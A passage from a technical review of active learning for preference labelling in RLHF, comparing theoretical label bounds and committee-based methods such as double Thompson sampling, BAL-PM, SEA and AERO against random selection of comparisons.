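1. Collect warm-up labels with a G-optimal design and fit the weights.
2. Set a precision $\epsilon$ and spread new labels over the pool so that the interval for every unsettled pair extends at most $\epsilon$ either side of the estimate.
3. Settle every pair whose estimated gap is larger than $\epsilon$.
4. Halve $\epsilon$ and repeat steps 2 and 3 until no unsettled pairs remain.
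5. Ask all the questions from the rounds again, and fit the final reward model to the new answers only.

The last step roughly doubles the cost, but it is needed because the confidence formula holds only if the pairs in the fitted data were chosen without using earlier answers. Liu and colleagues list valid inference from adaptively chosen comparisons as a largely open problem.

The label bound depends on how hard the particular pool is. Let $\lambda$ be a way of dividing the labels among the pairs and $H_\lambda$ the average Fisher information per label. The central quantity is

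$$\rho^*=\min_\lambda\max_z\frac{z^\top H_\lambda^{-1}z}{(\theta^\top z)^2},$$

the variance of an estimated gap relative to the gap's square, for the hardest pair under the best division. For a single pair this is $1/(p(1-p)\Delta^2)$, or about 2,500 at $p=0.51$ and 3.3 at $p=0.8$. Zhao and Jun prove that, with high probability, the algorithm finds every winner with a number of labels proportional to $\rho^*$, up to logarithms, plus terms for the warm-up and for keeping the confidence formula valid. The proof shows that each round removes every pair with a gap above $2\epsilon$, so later rounds spend labels only to settle closer pairs.

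They also show that $\rho^*$ is nearly the right measure. They derive a lower bound by finding a small change in the weights that reverses one preference and working out how many labels anyone would need to detect it. If no true preference is stronger than 0.99, $\rho^*$ is at most about 13 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound.

However, the additional terms can be very large. For ten features, 1,000 pairs, 95% confidence and no preference stronger than 0.8, the warm-up formula alone requires at least 4.9 million labels. The theorem also assumes that the reward is linear, that the learner knows a lower limit on $p(1-p)$, that no pair is an exact tie, and that repeated questions about the same pair get independent answers. When people provide the labels, the last condition probably means asking a new person each time.

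A simpler greedy rule selects the pair whose interval extends furthest past zero on the less likely side. Zhao and Jun compare it with Das and colleagues' rule on an example in which each of $d$ pairs depends on its own feature, all but one of the gaps are 1, and the last is $\epsilon$. Up to constants and logarithms, Das and colleagues' rule needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ labels and the greedy rule about $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a last gap of 0.04, ignoring those factors, Das and colleagues' rule needs 62,500 labels and the greedy rule 725. Das and colleagues' rule selects the clear pairs more often than the close one, because a label carries less Fisher information when one answer is much more likely, which leaves a wider interval.

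But 625 of those 725 labels go to a single pair on which people are split 51 to 49. Choosing the wrong answer there would lower the reward by only 0.04. That mistake would be acceptable under Das and colleagues' measure but a failure under Zhao and Jun's goal. Zhao and Jun reply that the worst-prompt measure also misses some errors, since a reward model can always rank the best of three answers first and still put the other two in the wrong order. They leave open how either kind of error affects the final language model.

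Asking only about near-ties is not enough either. In a simulation with 100 pairs and 15 features, Zhao and Jun gave all 40 close pairs the same feature difference, apart from its component along the true weights. A learner that always chose the pair with the smallest estimated gap used its labels on these pairs, which left the intervals for many easy pairs wide, and it settled far fewer pairs than any other method. A practical version of the round-based algorithm settled the most, though it was designed to settle pairs by this criterion.

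### Reward models drawn at random

*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) is the closest of these results to query by committee. In each round, the learner runs its current policy and its previous one to produce two trajectories. It asks a person to compare them only if two randomly drawn reward models would differ, on average, by more than a threshold $\epsilon$ in their estimates of the reward gap. Wilson and colleagues' query by disagreement also used a committee of two and a threshold, but it had no guarantee.

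For linear rewards, Wu and Sun draw the models from a normal distribution around the estimated weights. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the predicted gap, the gaps predicted by two draws differ by $2s/\sqrt\pi$ on average, or about $1.13s$. Ranking comparisons by this average difference therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the width of a confidence interval with the same covariance, so a committee doesn't improve the ranking for a linear learner. Random draws become useful when the reward is not linear and nobody can compute the interval directly.

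The first theorem assumes that the reward and the environment's behaviour are both linear in known features. Over enough rounds, the learner's average loss per round falls to about $\epsilon$ with fewer than roughly $1/\epsilon^2$ queries, ignoring factors that depend on the problem's difficulty. Accepting an average loss of 0.03 instead of 0.01 would therefore reduce the query bound by a factor of nine. A second theorem covers more general rewards but, like the 1997 proof, assumes that the truth comes from a known prior.

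Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* that $1/\epsilon^2$ is the best possible rate in general. Their learner faces a sequence of situations, which an adversary may choose. It keeps every preference function that is close enough to its past predictions, and requests a comparison only if those functions disagree about the best action. If the best action always leads by at least $\Delta$, the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and like $1/\Delta^2$ as the gap shrinks. This is because each query concerns a situation where two of the remaining functions differ by at least $\Delta$, which can happen only a limited number of times. A minimum gap thus restores the logarithmic growth proved in 1997.

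Zhao and Jun describe their bound as the first instance-dependent bound for their problem. Sekhari and colleagues gave an instance-dependent bound three years earlier, but for situations that arrive one at a time rather than in a fixed pool.

### Compared with the 1997 theorem

| | Freund and colleagues (1997) | Sekhari and colleagues | Wu and Sun | Das and colleagues | Zhao and Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
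| Noise | None | Random answers, known formula | Random answers, known formula | Bradley-Terry in the main theorem | Random answers, known formula |
| Realizable problem | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Prior | Required, but may be somewhat wrong | None | None for linear rewards, otherwise exact | None | None |
| Source of examples | Independent draws from one distribution | Any sequence of situations | Runs of the two latest policies | Fixed set of prompts and answers | Fixed pool of pairs |
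| Uncertainty | Two random hypotheses | Set of plausible functions | Random reward models | Confidence region for linear weights | Confidence region for linear weights |
| What the theorem bounds | Labels and error on new examples | Queries and total loss while learning | Queries and total loss while learning | Loss on the worst prompt | Labels to find every winner |
| Growth in labels | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $1/\Delta^2$ | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | About $1/\Delta^2$ for the closest pair |

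The new theorems drop the condition that every answer is correct, and most drop the prior. Wu and Sun's theorem also allows the examples to change as the policy improves, which happens in RLHF. But all of them still require a realizable problem and the formula for the noise. If people sometimes click at random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017, the plain Bradley-Terry formula is wrong. If the last-layer features cannot express what people value, the confidence region can shrink around the wrong weights. Liu and colleagues add that optimal designs for deep reward models rely on local approximations whose quality nobody has fully studied.

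The citations follow the same division. Das and colleagues cite Settles's survey for active learning in general, but neither the original papers on query by committee nor the theory of agnostic active learning. Zhao and Jun cite Kiefer and Wolfowitz on optimal design and several papers on uncertainty sampling, but neither they nor Liu and colleagues, in their survey, cite anything from those two groups of work. Sekhari and colleagues do cite Hanneke and Yang's work on noisy active learning. Wu and Sun cite it too, along with Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, but neither paper discusses the original work on query by committee.

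Zhao and Jun took the idea of working in rounds from research on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The $A^2$ algorithm of 2006 also worked in rounds. It was impractical, but its guarantee covers problems that are not realizable, which all four newer papers exclude.

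## Choosing comparisons for language models, 2024 to 2026

Gleave and Irving's committee saved no labels in 2022, when it chose among existing comparisons of summaries. A language model can also write new answers to a prompt, so an algorithm can choose which of them a person should compare. Since 2024, several teams have used committees to make this choice and reported needing far fewer labels. In April 2026, a team that tested a rule without a committee found that the rule usually did no better than random choice.

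### Two answers that might each be the best

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, write 100 answers to each prompt. Their committee was ten small networks that scored the answers using Gemini Nano's last-layer features. Training pulled each network towards its own random starting weights to keep the ten from becoming the same.

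Their best selection rule was double Thompson sampling:

1. Draw a committee member at random and take the answer it scores highest.
2. Draw a member at random again and take the answer that one scores highest.
3. If the two answers are the same, repeat step 2. After 30 failures, pick the second answer at random.
4. Ask which of the two answers is better.

Each random draw uses Thompson sampling, one of the rules Gleave and Irving had tried. If seven of the ten members share a favourite answer, it appears in more than 90% of the questions. An answer that is nobody's favourite almost never appears.

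Dwaracherla and colleagues compared this with a rule they call infomax, which selects the pair whose predicted preference probability varies most between committee members. Christiano and colleagues ranked pairs the same way in 2017.

| Answer | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 3 |
| Q | 4 | 5 |
| R | 1 | 4 |
| S | 1 | −3 |
| T | −3 | 1 |

Infomax selects S and T for comparison, because model 1 gives S a 98% chance of beating T and model 2 gives it 2%. The label would provide 0.87 bit of information. But both models score S and T well below the best answers, so the label would probably not change which answer the system gives. Double Thompson sampling selects P and Q, the two favourites. That label would provide only 0.30 bit, but it would help determine which answer is best.

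In the experiment, a program answered the questions using a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro. It chose its answers at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. When asked the same question twice, it gave the same answer only about 62% of the time, as it would if it picked the likelier answer about 74% of the time, so its answers were quite noisy.

Over five runs, infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Pairs drawn at random took 30,000 labels to reach a level that double Thompson sampling reached with about 3,000. The language model never changed. At test time it wrote 100 answers and the system returned the one with the highest predicted reward, so the experiment measured how well the reward model picked good answers.

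Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested whether the committee represented real uncertainty. If one member gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their average is 0.5, the same as for a fair coin. But the committee's probability of two yeses in a row is 0.41, against 0.25 for the coin, because a first yes would be evidence for the first member. On a test of such joint predictions, the committee did much better than a single network, although the two were about equally good at predicting one answer at a time. The committee's ten members represented some real uncertainty even though they shared all their features. Gleave and Irving had suspected that members built from one pretrained model would be too similar to be useful.

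### Learning while the language model changes

Three of the four researchers returned to the problem with a larger team in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which updated a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model after every batch of 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the current model generated 16 answers. The algorithm then applied the infomax rule, which had lost in 2024, and chose the pair whose predicted preference probability varied most across 100 committee members.

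They do not explain the change. One plausible reason is that the earlier language model kept producing the same poor answers, so infomax could keep selecting them. Once the language model learns from the labels, poor answers become rarer, and questions about the remaining candidates are more likely to be useful. Hu and colleagues had found the same with simulated robots, where questions about recent behaviour helped most.

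In an example from the paper, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The members disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." so the rule would avoid that pair. They disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral." so the rule would favor that one.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched one that had trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. That tenfold reduction includes the benefit of updating the language model throughout. It also depends on a small constant added to each training signal, without which the online system's quality eventually collapsed. The fairest test of the committee compares it with choosing two of the 16 answers at random in the same online system. The committee did better, but Asghari and colleagues show this only as curves and don't report how much of the reduction is due to the committee.

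They also project a thousandfold saving, with a million labels giving the same result as a billion under the older method. They fitted a curve to each system's win rate and extended it. The older method's curve extends to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used, so the projection is weak evidence. The oracle was again a program with Bradley-Terry noise. The algorithm chose only the answers, and they leave the choice of prompts to future work.

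### Repeated prompts in a fixed pool

Only one of these studies tested selection on real human judgements. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) used the same comparisons of Reddit summaries as Gleave and Irving. Its committee, a set of small networks on top of a frozen model with seven billion parameters, chose 320 comparisons at a time.

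Ranking comparisons by information gain, as in BALD, did no better than random choice on the Reddit data. Replacing the base model with a better pretrained one, of 70 billion or 140 billion parameters, did not change this.

They blame redundant batches. The pool had about 92,000 comparisons but only about 14,000 different prompts, and only about 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct. Their remedy, BAL-PM, adds a term for variety to the information gain $U$:

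$$U+\beta\left(\log D-\frac1d\,\psi(n+1)\right).$$

Here $D$ grows with the distance from the prompt to its nearest neighbours in the pool, and $n$ is the number of nearby prompts that already have labels. The digamma function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm. With the paper's settings of $\beta=0.01$ and $d=1$, the first labelled neighbour lowers a prompt's score by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.0033. The earlier committee A, with predictions of 0.60 and 0.40, has an information gain of 0.020 nat, so it takes four labelled neighbours to outweigh its disagreement. The algorithm updates $n$ after every pick within a batch, which takes far less computation than scoring the whole batch, as BatchBALD does.

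BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit data, and 68% fewer when Melo and colleagues tested the same reward models on summaries of news articles. They measured how much probability the reward models assigned to the human judgements, but did not use these models to train a language model. Both terms in the selection rule mattered. Replacing information gain with total uncertainty made the method much worse, as expected from the older work on noisy items.

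Redundancy may not explain Gleave and Irving's result, though. Their algorithm chose one comparison from each random group of 16, which limits how often it could choose the same prompt.

The variety term can also favour outliers, because $\log D$ is higher for prompts in sparse regions. McCallum and Nigam had guarded against this by multiplying disagreement by density. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the term could favour nonsensical prompts if these are spread out in the feature space.

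### Pairing a favourite with a challenger

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, argue that the right pair of answers to compare depends on who is comparing them. A company that asks its own users wants both answers to be good, so it should use double Thompson sampling. Paid annotators can read bad answers without harm, so for them the paper's method, SEA, picks the first answer by Thompson sampling and then picks the second whose estimated chance of beating the first varies most across the committee.

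In the example with five answers, suppose SEA draws model 1 and starts with P. It then picks R, which has a 2% chance of beating P under model 1 and a 73% chance under model 2. Double Thompson sampling would never choose R because neither model ranks R first, but the label provides 0.47 bit of information and the comparison still includes one of the leading answers.

SEA trains the language model by direct preference optimization (DPO) or a similar method. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, without first training a separate reward model. SEA still uses a committee of reward models to choose the questions and supply some additional labels.

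The tests used summaries of Reddit posts and models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. To reach a given quality, SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as random pairs from the same current model. In a separate comparison of selection rules, SEA's pairs gave the best final model, followed by pairs chosen purely for uncertainty, and then by double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues had found that double Thompson sampling did better than choosing purely for uncertainty. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that double Thompson sampling picks two answers of similar quality, from which DPO learns little.

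The main oracle was a reward model that always chose the answer it scored higher. The results varied more with GPT-4o-mini, a less predictable judge, but SEA still did best.

### Asking only about disputed prompts

All these methods except BAL-PM take the prompts as given. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, November 2026) uses a committee to decide which prompts need outside labels. It cites the 1992 and 1997 papers on query by committee as its basis and takes its measure of disagreement from Argamon-Engelson and Dagan.

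The committee has 20 small networks on a shared encoder. For each batch of 128 prompts, AERO works as follows:

1. The current language model writes 20 answers to each prompt.
2. Each committee member votes for its favourite answer, and the prompt's score is the entropy of the vote shares.
3. An automatic threshold divides the batch into disputed and undisputed prompts.
4. For a disputed prompt, the algorithm picks a favourite and a challenger, much as SEA does, and asks the oracle.
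5. For an undisputed prompt, it takes the pair with the most one-sided average prediction and lets the committee supply the label.
6. The language model trains on both kinds of label by DPO. The committee trains only on the oracle's.

The vote entropy is zero if all 20 members vote for the same answer, 0.42 nat if they split 17 to 3, and 0.69 nat if they split 10 to 10. In an audit of one run, the median prompt had a vote entropy close to 0.42 nat.

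The threshold comes from Otsu's method, which Otsu published in 1979 for separating an image's foreground from its background. It tries every cut through the sorted scores and keeps the one with the largest value of

$$w_0w_1(u_0-u_1)^2,$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of prompts on each side and $u_0$ and $u_1$ their average scores. For scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, a cut in the middle gives 0.16, and moving it by one place gives 0.10. The threshold is relative to the batch, so the algorithm would still call some prompts disputed even if the committee nearly agreed about all of them. In the main experiment, the disputed share of a batch ranged from 19% to 66%.

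AERO also drops pairs that look like a matter of taste. It averages the entropy of the members' individual predictions, the term BALD subtracts as aleatoric uncertainty, and rejects the pair if the average is above 0.6 nats. For example, it rejects a pair if every member predicts 60:40, because the average is 0.67, but keeps one if half the members predict 95% and half predict 5%, because the average is only 0.20.

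The paper's listing of the algorithm chooses the challenger as SEA does, except that it picks the answer whose reward gap to the favourite varies most across models, rather than the one whose chance of winning varies most. Starting from P in the five-answer example, this rule picks T, because the gap is 8 under one model and 2 under the other. But P is likely to beat T under both models, so the label provides only 0.06 bit, compared with 0.47 for R.

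### What AERO saved

Singhal and colleagues tested the final models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with fixed reference answers. The win rates below correct for the judge's preference for long answers. The number of oracle labels is in brackets, and "online DPO" uses random pairs from the current model.

| Model | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
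|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.06% | 8.81% (64,000) | 11.54% (45,300) | 11.71% (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.14% | 12.85% (64,000) | 14.23% (45,300) | 15.32% (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.71% | 40.47% (38,400) | 44.36% (27,300) | 44.39% (18,300) |

On Llama-3-8B, AERO matched SEA with a third fewer labels. That result comes from one run of each method, whereas the SEA and AERO results for the smaller models average three runs. With 805 instructions, the sampling error alone is probably more than one percentage point. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the win rates after a correction for style were 17.2% for AERO's 8B model, 17.7% for online DPO's and 17.0% for the untrained model, so that test did not distinguish them.

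The most useful control sent the same share of prompts to the oracle but picked them at random instead of by the committee's vote. Everything else stayed the same, including the committee's own labels. On Llama-3.2-1B, AERO had a higher average win rate than this control at every label budget the two shared, and did better overall in all three paired runs. So the committee's disagreement seems to identify prompts where outside labels are more useful, at least for this small model.

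The automatic threshold matters less. Singhal and colleagues also tried sending fixed shares of the most disputed prompts to the oracle, with one run for each share. The win rates here are against the untrained model, as judged by the oracle.

| Share sent to the oracle | Oracle labels | Win rate after 500 batches |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.2% |
| 25% | 16,700 | 65.6% |
| Automatic, about 46% on average | About 27,000 | 63.8% to 64.6% |
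| 65% | 39,800 | 66.8% |

Requesting labels for about 15% of prompts worked about as well as requesting them for about 65%. Otsu's method finds a gap in the scores without accounting for how useful a label would be, so it probably requested many labels that the system did not need.

The committee's own labels were less reliable than its agreement suggested. In the audit, the oracle agreed with only 76% of 6,381 committee labels, even though these were for the pairs the committee was most confident about. Errors shared by all members would produce this result. Keeping these labels out of the committee's training stops it from learning its own mistakes, but the language model still learns those mistakes.

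The 1997 theorem does not cover AERO. The language model keeps changing the distribution of answers, the 20 networks are not random draws from a posterior, and the committee is deliberately much smaller than the reward model it is trained to imitate, so the problem is unlikely to be realizable. AERO does meet the theorem's condition of noiseless answers, because its oracle is a program that never contradicts itself. Removing the filter for matters of taste made only a small difference, but this test cannot show how much the filter would help with noisy feedback, because the oracle answers near-ties as consistently as any other question. Singhal and colleagues list noisy or human feedback as future work.

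Over three runs on the smallest model, AERO used 110,200 fewer oracle labels than online DPO but about 93 more GPU-hours. If people had supplied the labels, AERO would have saved about $143,000 at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per judgement, easily enough to pay for the extra computing.

### Random choice against one model's confidence

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, also trained language models by online DPO, but found little benefit from choosing the comparisons. They used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and tested harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges that labelled the pairs ranged from a weak older reward model, DeBERTa, to three versions of GPT-5. Each result is an average of three runs.

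They tested a single selection rule, which doesn't use a committee. It first keeps the prompts for which the language model's answers have the highest entropy, then picks the pairs of answers to those prompts with the largest gap in implicit reward. In DPO, an answer's implicit reward depends on how much more likely training has made that answer. A large gap means the model is already confident which answer is better. A label could correct a confident mistake, but the model learns little from it if it was already right.

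The table shows some of the win rates against the model before DPO.

| Task and model | Judge | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | Beaver, a safety reward model | 54.9% | 75.9% |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork, a strong reward model | 92.5% | 72.0% |
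| Helpfulness, Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 62.3% | 64.3% |

Random choice had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Some differences were well within the variation between runs.

A higher win rate did not always mean a better model. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver as the judge, the win rate rose above 70%, but by the end the model gave empty answers to all 16 sample prompts. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. For Gemma-2B on harmlessness, choosing pairs at random lowered accuracy by about 10 points with Beaver and 12 with DeBERTa because some runs collapsed, while selection left it almost unchanged. They suggest that selection might make fragile training more stable. But this benefit was not reliable, since on general instructions with DeBERTa, selection lowered Llama-3.2-3B's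 accuracy by 9 points while random choice raised it by 1.

Selection also made each cycle of asking for labels and training take about 20 times as long, 181 seconds instead of 9. This is a strong objection when a program supplies the labels but a weak one when people do, because the extra three minutes on one GPU would cost less than a single $1.30 human judgement at any GPU price below about $27 an hour.

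Oh and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that modern language models learn most of what they need in pretraining, so alignment mainly adjusts their style, which many different comparisons can do. The second is that the answers come from the current model, so even a random pair is relevant. Neither explanation was tested directly. Both would explain why selection performs about as well as random choice, but not why it did worse with every GPT-5 judge. That pattern suggests that this selection rule picked worse comparisons than random choice did.

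### Why the results differ

Liu, Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence for reconciling the two findings. They tested SEA alongside Active Preference Learning (APL), the method that Oh and colleagues' rule follows. With a one-billion-parameter model, APL needed far fewer labels than random choice. At 6.9 billion parameters that advantage disappeared, as Oh and colleagues' account of strong pretrained models would predict. But SEA kept its advantage at 6.9 billion, so a larger pretrained model does not by itself make selection useless, and the choice of rule seems to matter more than model size.

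SEA and AERO have another advantage over random choice, because their committees supply extra labels for training the language model without further queries to the annotator. These labels account for some but not all of their lead over online DPO. In SEA's tests at one billion parameters, choosing pairs by committee helped even without the committee's labels, and AERO did worse when it kept the labels but chose pairs at random. Both controls used small models. None of these studies ran these controls at seven billion parameters or more, or tried a committee on Oh and colleagues' tasks.

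Both sides used programs as oracles, so the kind of oracle does not explain the difference. Committees also helped when the program's answers were noisy, but the noise followed the Bradley-Terry model, which the learners assumed. The one-third saving that Melo and colleagues found on real judgements is therefore the best guide to what a committee might save with people, though it required a rule against repeated prompts. A project that collects new human comparisons would still have to test its committee against random pairs from the current model.

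### What laboratories disclose

Dwaracherla and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2024 that RLHF systems typically draw prompts from a corpus and sample both answers at random from the language model. Theirs is the only description of common practice in these papers that comes from inside a large laboratory. Asghari and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, took their prompts from an internal collection that Google routinely uses for training, and deliberately left out details needed to reproduce their system. Neither group reports whether Google chooses comparisons by committee for the models it releases.

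Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that ChatGPT sometimes shows its users two answers and asks which they prefer. They take this as an example of a company asking strategically while keeping both answers good. Users can't see how OpenAI picks the prompts or the answers, so the feature isn't evidence that OpenAI uses a committee.
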